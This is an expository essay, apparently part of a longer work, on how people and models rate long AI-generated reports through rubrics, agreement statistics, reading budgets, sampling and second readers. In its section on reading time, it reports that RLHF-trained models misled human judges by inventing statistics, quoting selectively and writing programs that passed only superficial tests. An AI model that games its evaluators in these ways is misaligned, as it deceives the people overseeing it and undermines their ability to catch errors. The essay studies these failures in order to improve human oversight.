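El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich simply asked inspectors what share of the defects they thought they had found. If someone has found 15 defects and guesses that this is 75 percent, the estimated total is 20. Thirty developers at Bosch Telecom each inspected one of three code modules, with 8 to 11 known defects, and then made a guess. The typical error in the estimated total was zero, and half of the estimates fell between 25 percent too low and 21 percent too high. Using the estimates to decide whether to reinspect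 was generally at least as good as never reinspecting, and much better when the limits were strict.

This is surprisingly good, but the developers were on a training course and may have guessed a reasonable total just because they expected each module to contain a handful of planted defects. A modest error in the total can also mean a large error in the number of defects that remain. If a developer finds 5 of 10 defects and estimates the total at 7.5, the estimate is 25 percent too low, but the implied number of remaining defects is 2.5 instead of 5, which is 50 percent too low.

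## Rubrics and divided roles for people who rate long AI outputs

A sampled check produces a verdict on a document rather than a list of all its defects. People who rate long AI outputs usually need a verdict too. A rater may choose the better of two reports that different systems wrote on the same question, score a long answer about a medical problem, or review the files a system produced over hours of programming. Researchers use the ratings to compare systems, and developers also use them to train a system to produce more of what raters score highly.

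This work has much in common with inspection, but it differs in four ways:

- The rater has no author to question. The system can answer questions about its report, but each answer is another text to check.
- The prose is fluent throughout. In a colleague's document, a muddled paragraph often marks a place where the author was unsure. Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, describe an AI report on leaving a job to take a doctorate. It moved smoothly from the financial risks to the career benefits without ever weighing one against the other.
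- There is much more to read. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, studied "deep research" systems, which search the web and write up what they find. Their reports run from 5,000 to over 50,000 tokens, or roughly 4,000 to 40,000 words. One system gave 111 citations with 81 percent accuracy, which leaves about 21 faulty ones.
- The rater has to give a score. Nobody is going to correct the report, and a score is useful only if other raters would give a similar one.

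A list of defects can still be useful. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) argues that people struggle to judge which of two long outputs is better overall when each contains different faults. It proposes marking the type and place of each error and training on those marks. The marks resemble the record a moderator keeps in an inspection.

### How researchers write rubrics

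A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a rater uses to score an output. A general rubric applies to every output of a certain kind. For example, *DEER* (2025) has 101 items for research reports, grouped into 7 dimensions and 25 sub-dimensions.

A task-specific rubric is written for a single question. Sharma and colleagues had one person draft each question and its criteria, a second work on them with the first until both approved, and a third make the final adjustments. These experts had strong technical backgrounds and knew the subjects they worked on, but were not specialists in each one. They produced 2,593 criteria for 101 questions in over 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours a question. Some criteria cover things the user didn't ask for but would expect, such as the side effects of a medical treatment.

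Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 and 5 mark mandatory criteria, and negative weights apply to errors. The rater's verdict counts as 1 if the report satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't:

score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

In *LifeSearch* (2026), tasks have 19.8 criteria on average, with weights from 0 to 1. About 40 percent of the criteria name a particular number, event or document, which gives the rater something definite to look for.

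The most elaborate rubrics are in *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Working with an author of each paper, the team divided its contributions into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. This took several weeks per paper and produced 8,316 pass-or-fail items in total. The score for a larger requirement is the weighted average of its parts. For example, a result with weight 2 that scores 50 percent and one with weight 1 that scores 100 percent together score 67 percent.

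A general rubric is similar to an inspection checklist, but it also sets how much each finding counts. Inspectors build a checklist from the defects they found in earlier documents, whereas the writer of a task-specific rubric starts from what a good answer would contain. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a set of health conversations published in 2025. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applies 41,180 HealthBench criteria to Google's AI-written search summaries. Of those, 70 percent likewise describe content that should appear, and the other 30 percent describe content to avoid.

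### Whether a rubric makes raters agree

Zhao and colleagues tested this by having three trained experts decide which report in each of 200 pairs of research reports had the better logic, or call it a tie. The experts worked with no rubric, with fixed definitions of eight dimensions, and with a task-specific rubric that an AI model had written after seeing both reports. That rubric had a question for each dimension, pointers to passages in the reports, and examples of good and bad handling.

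| | Raters agreed | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 70% | 53% | 0.37 |
| General rubric | 79% | 36% | 0.67 |
| Task-specific rubric | 82% | 37% | 0.71 |

Kappa measures how far raters moved from chance agreement towards perfect agreement. Without a rubric it is (0.701 − 0.526) / (1 − 0.526) = 0.37. The chance figures are calculated from the published values in the other two columns. Chance agreement fell because raters with a rubric spread their answers more evenly over the three options. If it had stayed at 53 percent, kappa would have risen only to 0.55 with the general rubric and 0.61 with the task-specific one. The general rubric clearly helped, but with 200 pairs, the further 3-point gain in agreement from the task-specific rubric could easily be random variation.

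Raters who follow the pointers to the same passages will tend to agree, but they will also tend to miss the same errors elsewhere. This would be a drawback in an inspection, but researchers judge a rating team by how closely its members agree.

Agreement was lowest on internal consistency, with a kappa of 0.35 under the general rubric and 0.42 under the task-specific one. Kappa was at least 0.64 on every other dimension. Zhao and colleagues give an example of an inconsistency from a report that divided Chinese households into nine strata. The shares without the richest stratum were 1, 10, 45, 25 and 25 percent, which add up to 106 percent.

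In other studies, experts comparing two research reports agreed about as often as Zhao's raters did without a rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 71 percent agreement on 5,651 pairs, with a kappa of 0.43, and more agreement on law than on the arts. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) reports 68 percent. Some of its measures exclude the tasks on which experts disagreed most, so they cover only the easier cases.

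Agreement on single items can be much higher or just as low. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), PhD-level annotators made 3,695 decisions on whether 12 reports contained particular pieces of knowledge, with a kappa of 0.84.

Physicians agreed much less often when they applied HealthBench's shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, nearly always two per case. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. Because 77 percent of all judgments were favourable, two people answering at random in that proportion would disagree 35 percent of the time, so kappa is only about 0.36. Agreement was probably lower than in *DRBench Pro* because many HealthBench criteria require an opinion about what is appropriate, not a search for a fact.

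However, the criterion physicians were applying explained only 4 to 7 percent of the variation in whether they disagreed. They disagreed in 28 percent of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or left out something they needed to know, compared with 13 percent when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A rubric writer could prevent some disagreement by stating what raters should assume about the user, although missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation.

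Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, far less than the differences between inspectors might suggest. But this figure reflects differences in leniency, not accuracy, since two physicians who each approve 77 percent of answers may approve different ones.

Smaller judgments may also make scores steadier. In *LongEval* (2023), a study of long-document summaries, the standard deviation between raters' scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 when they judged each clause of a summary for faithfulness to its source. Averaging about seven independent judgments would have the same effect, so the raters may have been no better at judging any single clause. Averaging reduces random errors but doesn't remove errors that all the raters share.

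High agreement can also mean that people approve almost everything. Three people reviewed the draft criteria for *CompareDR* (2026) and were unanimous on 93 percent of decisions to keep, revise or remove a criterion. They would have been unanimous just as often if each had independently kept 97.6 percent of the criteria.

### Whether raters with a rubric are right

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring accuracy. Two experienced raters judged which answer was better in 100 pairs for which the researchers already had a preferred answer. The pairs came from chat, programming, science and safety questions, not long reports. The raters chose the preferred answer 92 percent of the time with rubrics written by people and 61 percent of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini model. Guessing would give 50 percent.

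No group worked without a rubric, so the experiment can't show whether the poor rubrics misled the raters or just failed to help. The gap is probably wider than in ordinary work, because the researchers picked difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer or better presented. But a rubric can reverse a verdict. In one case, a user asked for explicit content about a real person. The rubric written by people required a refusal, while the one written by a model rewarded an answer for supplying the details.

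A model also wrote Zhao's task-specific rubrics, yet raters agreed most when using them. The two results are compatible, because raters who follow the same bad rubric will agree on the wrong answer. Zhao's raters could also reject rubrics that made no sense, and the model was given the reports before it wrote the rubrics.

There seems to be no inspection-style experiment in which people look for known errors in a long AI report. Zhao and colleagues planted defects in a sample of 300 cases, each in one dimension of the rubric, but had AI models judge the results. Giving the same material to people, with and without the rubric, would show whether a rubric helps them catch errors as well as agree with each other.

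Applying a rubric can take a long time. Starace and colleagues found that an expert took tens of hours to grade one attempt to reproduce a paper, using rubrics that averaged about 416 items per paper. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three engineers took 68 minutes per case to compare pairs of test plans and code on five dimensions.

### When a model applies the rubric

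Because people take so long to grade these outputs, researchers often have an AI model apply the rubric and use human verdicts only to check the model's grading. Starace and colleagues' model cost about $66 to grade each attempt and reached an F1 score of 0.83 against expert graders.

Sharma and colleagues compared models with nine experts on 303 reports. The F1 scores, averaged over the possible verdicts, were 0.72 to 0.76 when the verdicts were only yes and no. They were 0.53 to 0.57 with "partially satisfied" as a third option, and the researchers concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity. Part of the drop comes from having more verdicts to choose from, since guessing would score about 0.5 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three. The annotators in *DRBench Pro* also had a "partially satisfied" option and still agreed closely.

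Adding short examples to the criteria raised the yes-or-no scores by 1 to 3 points, while letting a model expand the wording lowered them by about 20. These figures measure how well a model imitates people, not how well people use a rubric. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a similar problem in its subtitle: clarifying rubrics made models agree more with each other, but not with people.

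### Reports that satisfy every item and are still wrong

Suppose a city asks an AI system whether to replace its diesel buses, and the report includes this passage: "An electric bus costs $750,000, compared with $500,000 for a diesel bus, and saves $20,000 a year. The city will recover the extra cost in eight years, well within the 12-year life of a bus, so it should replace the fleet."

A rater scores it with four mandatory criteria:

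| Criterion | Weight | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the purchase prices | 4 | Yes |
| Gives the yearly saving | 4 | Yes |
| Gives the time needed to recover the extra cost | 4 | Yes |
| Makes a clear recommendation | 5 | Yes |

The score is 17/17. But $250,000 divided by $20,000 a year is 12.5 years, longer than a bus lasts, so the report's argument for buying the buses fails.

The rubric writer could change the third criterion to "finds that recovering the extra cost takes about 12.5 years". The report would then score 13/17, or 76 percent, still above the 68 percent average of the best system in Sharma and colleagues' study. Adding a criterion with a weight of −5 for recommending buses that don't pay for themselves would lower the score to 8/17, or 47 percent.

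Both changes require the writer to work out the answer in advance and predict how a system might go wrong. Writers can do this for some questions, but people often ask open-ended questions because nobody has worked out the answer. *RubricAtlas* (2026) uses criteria drawn from expert reports of the same type to check whether an analysis is complete. It treats the validity of the argument separately because its general rules for judging arguments need more testing.

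Criteria about content also favour long reports. In Sharma and colleagues' data, for two of the three systems, longer reports scored somewhat higher (r = 0.24 to 0.28). The researchers thought this mostly reflected the extra information, though they couldn't rule out a bias towards length. Either way, an additional false statement doesn't lower a report's score unless a criterion covers it.

How a rubric combines its items can make gaps worse. HealthBench lets strengths offset failures. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, which rules out thin answers, but a response that meets 29 and fails the one about a dangerous dose still gets credit. A safer rule would fail any output that misses a mandatory criterion, just as an inspection's exit criteria can stop a document for major defects, however well written the rest is.

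Raters could also note any serious error that no criterion covers, preferably before they open the rubric. In the Ibadan experiment, students with a checklist stopped reading sooner, and raters may likewise feel finished once they have marked every item.

### Dividing the work among raters

Three people could divide the bus report between them. One checks the sources and might find that the $20,000 saving comes from a city with much cheaper electricity. Another repeats the calculations and gets 12.5 years instead of eight. The third reads the report as the city official who has to decide, and notices that it leaves out the cost of charging equipment.

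No published experiment appears to compare raters divided in this way with raters who all have the same instructions. Sharma and colleagues gave three people different roles, but for writing the rubric rather than for rating. Every rater in Zhao's study judged all eight dimensions. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) divides the work between software and people. Software gives preliminary scores for comprehensiveness, insight and instruction following, which raters revise where necessary, but raters judge readability without preliminary scores. This saves effort, but people may accept a plausible score that they would not have given themselves. Sharma and colleagues had their experts write criteria from scratch to avoid the same risk.

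In requirements inspections, dividing readers into users, designers and testers probably raised the share of defects a team found by no more than about 3 percentage points, since many omissions caused problems for readers in every role. People given different roles for rating AI reports might overlap less in what they find. A rater who never opens a source can't see that a citation is wrong, and a wrong calculation can look right until someone repeats it.

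However, the more narrowly raters work, the larger the share of errors each must find in their own area to match raters with identical instructions. Suppose three raters with identical instructions each find 30 percent of the errors, so that together they find 66 percent. The table shows what share three specialists would have to find in their own areas to match them, if every error belongs to one of the three areas and all raters work independently.

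| Each specialist finds in the other two areas | Needed in own area to match |
|---|---|
| 0% | 66% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 30% | 30% |

The first row describes a source checker who never reads the argument. With 21 faulty citations among 111, the checker would have to find about 14, whereas a rater with general instructions would find about six. Someone who does nothing else may be able to do this, but only with enough time to open most of the sources. As with perspectives, errors outside all three areas would raise the requirement further.

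To show that divided roles are worthwhile, an experiment would therefore have to give both kinds of team the same total hours and the same reports, with known errors inside and outside the three areas. Together, the specialists would have to find more of the errors, without raising so many false alarms that checking them cancels the benefit. As with scenarios, the experiment would need another group with assignments but no procedures to show whether the assignment alone is enough.

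The experiment would also need a second set of specialists to rate at least some of the reports. If only one person judges the sources, nobody can tell whether a low score reflects a bad report or a strict rater.

If scores vary between rating teams as much as they did between the student teams that used scenarios, a study would need about 13 teams of three in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point advantage, and about 140 teams in each group for the same chance of detecting a 3-point advantage.

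## Reading time, sampling and second readers for long AI outputs

Raters with a good rubric and a clear role still need time to use them, and they often get very little. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct. A language model had picked one of the answers and argued for it. The passage was roughly 4,000 words long, which takes at least 13 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. In another test, people had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests.

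People judged the outputs each model produced before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what people, or a stand-in for their judgment, would approve. For the passages, Wen and colleagues used two stand-ins in training.

| | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
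| Passages, ratings of similar answers | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programs | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The training barely made the outputs more correct, but people became worse at judging them. In the second row, they did worse than chance. The trained models invented statistics, quoted the passage selectively, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people thought to run.

People tried as hard after the training as before it. They used the full three minutes both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs after the training (558 seconds against 540). But Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, so their experiment can't show how many errors another ten minutes would have prevented. The models were also small, and are now several generations old.

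Longer checks don't guarantee a good result either. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, describes OpenAI contractors who typically took about 50 minutes to review one short piece of code. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, but still caught far fewer planted bugs than a model did.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had raters look up whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. At first, the raters checked about 25 sentences an hour and got 75 percent right. In a later round, raters from the same pool took nearly twice as long per sentence on average, and those working without help got 83 percent right. The extra time may have contributed to the improvement, but the raters also had more practice by then, and the average time includes raters who had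 an AI assistant's output to read.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. They found that much longer completion times did not consistently raise accuracy. More time may therefore help raters judge AI outputs, but this is unproven unless the limit is too short for anyone to read the text.

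### A budget for 40 pages

In *DeepResearchEval* (2026), reports from most deep research systems averaged more than 10,000 characters, or about six pages of 300 words, and three systems averaged several tens of thousands. A 40-page report of 12,000 words is at the long end but well within the range Sharma and colleagues found.

| Way of reading the report | Hours for one person |
|---|---|
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory's meeting limit, 20 pages an hour | 2 |
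| Gilb's upper limit, 2 pages an hour | 20 |
| 1 page an hour, comfortably within Gilb's limit | 40 |
| Four sampled pages, at 1 page an hour | 4 |
| Looking up every sentence, at the pace of Jain and colleagues' raters | 24 to 46 |

The two hours in the first row understate the staff time, because they cover only a meeting that about five people attended after preparing. The laboratory spent about 19 staff hours finding the defects in an average package of 35 pages, or 21 to 22 hours for 40 pages at the same rate.

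The last row assumes 600 sentences of 20 words, and its estimate is probably too high because neighbouring sentences often share a source and some need none. Still, three unrelated ways of working suggest that a careful check of 40 pages takes half a working week or more. Even at Gilb's pace, Götz expected checkers to miss most of the defects.

According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), people can't infer from an output's length how long it will take to check, because that depends on the novelty of the claims, the available evidence, the checker's expertise and the consequences of relying on the result. Sharma and colleagues describe a report with 111 citations. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than nine hours, not counting the time needed to check the argument.

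*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes an AI-assisted climate report, and the time spent on it falls in the same range. The report's 13 authors logged a total of 46 hours and 33 minutes, though that includes writing and some idle minutes.

### When output grows faster than review

Few organisations can spend a week on each report. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that had a similar shortage of readers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting.

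The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, about 1.5-fold, to the developers' own use of AI. The company's total output grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing it grew only 1.5 times.

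| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

With 3.1 times as many pull requests, these shares imply that the number with a human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

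He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that were never merged rose from 9 to 15 percent. The share of reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after merging an AI-written change. This is good evidence against a sudden large increase in broken code.

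It is much weaker evidence that review still works, because a revert rate depends on the quality of the code that arrives as well as on what reviewers catch. In this invented example, 1,000 changes arrive in each period and developers later revert a fifth of the defective ones that get through:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a serious defect | 100 | 70 |
| Caught in review | 50 | 20 |
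| Merged with the defect | 50 | 50 |
| Reverted | 10 | 10 |
| Share of defects that review caught | 50% | 29% |

The revert rate has stayed the same, but this could happen if review had become much worse or if automated reviewers were catching everything people used to catch. These data can't distinguish the two cases. The revert rate also doesn't count problems that make code hard to maintain without breaking it, and most of the issues AT&T's inspectors recorded had no effect on how the software ran. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability.

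The same caution applies to people who rate AI reports. If user complaints stay level while raters spend less time on each report, the raters may still be catching the errors, or both raters and users may be missing them.

### Sampling when one wrong step spoils the rest

The four-hour sample takes the least time of the careful options in the budget, and it works well for faults that recur. In the report where 19 percent of the citations were faulty, someone who opened 20 of them at random would have had about a 1 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. Opening 20 citations takes less than two hours.

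An argument is different, because its conclusion may depend on every step. If a report's conclusion rests on 20 steps and each has a 95 percent chance of being right, all 20 are right only 36 percent of the time. A reader who checks four of the steps will find nothing wrong 81 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance that all 20 are right, each step would need to be right 99.5 percent of the time. To establish that rate with 95 percent confidence, readers would have to check about 600 steps without finding a mistake, the equivalent of reading 30 such reports in full. Checking a sample of steps can therefore justify rejecting a report, but it can't show that the conclusion is sound.

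An early error can also be easier to catch when later pages repeat it. Suppose the bus report first gives a mistaken figure for the annual saving on page 6 and uses it on 11 later pages. A random sample of four of the report's 40 pages has a 10 percent chance of including page 6. A reader who only checks that each page makes sense will see nothing wrong on the other 11, because they use the figure consistently. Tracing each figure back to its source will expose the mistake from any of the 12 pages, and the sample has a 78 percent chance of including at least one of them. Gilb's slow pace leaves time for this tracing, so a fast reader who samples more pages may learn less.

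Starting from the recommendation may work even better than choosing pages at random. The reader can list the figures and claims the recommendation depends on and check those first. The experiments with ranked use cases support this approach for software designs, where it led readers to more of the serious defects. It could plausibly extend to AI reports.

Reading a sample of pages, however it is chosen, does not show what a report leaves out. The AI-generated literature review in *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) seemed competent at first but omitted eleven of the papers assigned to it. Anyone could find this in a few minutes by comparing the reference list with the assigned papers, but reading four pages closely would probably not reveal it.

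Sampling cannot show that a mathematical proof is correct, because one failed step can invalidate the result. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes a long counterexample that a researcher worked out with GPT-5.4 Pro. The model spent twelve and a half hours on verification, the final check needed computer algebra, and the human review was "extremely tedious".

Researchers who compare systems must also choose between reading a few reports thoroughly and reading parts of many. The human evaluation in *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) used four people and 20 reports from each of two systems. If one system wins 14 of 20 such comparisons, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent. At a page an hour, a team with 80 hours could read two 40-page reports in full, or four pages from each of 20. The second plan is probably better for estimating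 how often a system gets its facts wrong, because reports on different questions vary so much, but it would be a poor way to judge the reports' arguments.

### Voting, pooling and discussion

Direct evidence supports having several people rate the same output independently. In the first round of Jain and colleagues' experiment, single raters judged 75.1 percent of the sentences correctly, and the majority of five or six raters judged 80.6 percent correctly. The majority of five raters would have been right about 90 percent of the time if their mistakes had been independent. The mistakes were not independent, presumably because some sentences misled most people.

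Voting also helps more on some tasks than on others, because it can't correct a mistake that most raters make. In Shi and colleagues' study, single raters scored 71 percent and committees of three scored 80 percent on questions that people could answer by looking up facts. When judging whether a model had lied, single raters scored 46 percent and committees 47 percent.

A majority vote suits a single verdict, such as whether a sentence is accurate, but it is a bad way to combine lists of errors in a long report. If three raters each independently notice 30 percent of the errors, together they find 66 percent, but only 22 percent are noticed by two or more raters. Keeping only the errors reported by a majority therefore discards two thirds of what the team found. The team should instead pool the lists, as a nominal team does, and then check each reported error.

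Two readers of a long document are less likely to raise the same points because there is so much to comment on. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that only 3.4 percent of the criticisms from two human reviewers of the same Nature-family paper coincided.

Discussion could help at the checking stage. The raters in the experiments by Jain and by Shi worked alone, so the evidence on discussion has to come from inspections, where meetings removed some false alarms but rarely found much that was new. Discussion is therefore doubtful as a way to find errors in AI outputs. A short conversation about errors that only one person reported is more promising, provided everyone has written down their own findings first. One rater who has opened a source and seen that it contradicts the report should prevail over two who haven't.

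### A model as the second reader

When a second reader would need another 40 hours, a model is an obvious substitute. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on mistakes, and tested it on code that ChatGPT had written. To get difficult test cases, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and check that CriticGPT sometimes missed them.

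| Who wrote the critique | Errors caught | False alarms and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Most | Most |
| Contractors starting from CriticGPT's comments | About as many as CriticGPT | In between |

Having contractors review the model's comments removed false alarms but found hardly any more errors. The comments were already filled in when the contractors started, and they often deleted one but rarely added their own, so they were editing a list more than reading the code. The snippets were also short, so the experiment is weak evidence about reviewing a program spread over many files or a 40-page report.

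McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24 percent of cases. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they did so in 6 percent of cases. The difference probably overstates the benefit of the critiques, because the critic had apparently selected the answers in the first group, and a person who has just read a critique may be too ready to agree with it.

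Later experiments tested whether people and models together give more accurate verdicts than either alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers factual questions, reasoning over long texts and deception detection. The final column of the table gives the best or average result when a rule chooses between the human's answer and the model's.

| Experiment | People | Model | Combined |
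|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, sentences | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | about 50% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, safety tasks | 62.5% | 65.3% | On average 0.3 points below the better of the two |

Jain and colleagues got the clearest gain. They kept the model's verdict where it was confident and had people judge the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences. When those people saw the evidence the model had found, but not its verdict, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3 percent. That is about 70 fewer wrong verdicts than the model alone would have given. The rating took roughly 100 hours, or nearly an hour and a half per error avoided.

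Shi and colleagues found that people were right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 12.7 percent of items. The model alone scored 65.3 percent, so someone who always knew which to believe would score 78.0 percent. None of the rules the researchers tried came close, because neither people's confidence nor the model's was a reliable sign of who was right.

People who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, corrected only 20.6 percent of its errors, compared with 36.7 percent for people who worked alone. That lowers the best possible combined score from 78.0 to about 72.4 percent. Shi and colleagues did not assign people to the conditions at random, so part of the drop may come from differences between the groups. But Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in a more controlled comparison. When the model's verdict was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did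 worse than unaided raters, while raters who saw only the evidence did not.

A person may still be a more useful second reader than another model. Sonnet and Google's Gemini tended to fail on the same test items, and combining the two could score at most 74.9 percent, compared with 78 to 79 percent for either model combined with people. In reviews of Nature-family papers, different AI reviewers repeated one another more often (20.9 percent) than an AI and a human reviewer did (5.1 percent).

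The same study estimates the false alarm rate on long documents, though people rather than AI wrote them. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8 percent were correct. At that rate, about four of every 20 such points would be wrong, and dismissing them at ten minutes each would take 40 minutes, much less than a second careful reading of 40 pages. However, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a less favorable view from people who received such reviews. In a survey after a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, 49.4 percent of respondents agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 13.8 percent said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

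In tests on AI outputs, using a model as second reader has therefore helped find more errors, but it has also raised more false alarms. People may not reliably correct the model after seeing its verdict, so it is safer for them to read first and list the errors they find before opening the model's list. Shi and colleagues propose testing this order, which follows from their results, but they haven't tried it. Whatever the order, a team would need to keep measuring the benefit, because it can disappear. By the last round of Jain and colleagues' experiment, the raters had become good enough that the model's evidence no longer helped them, and seeing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.
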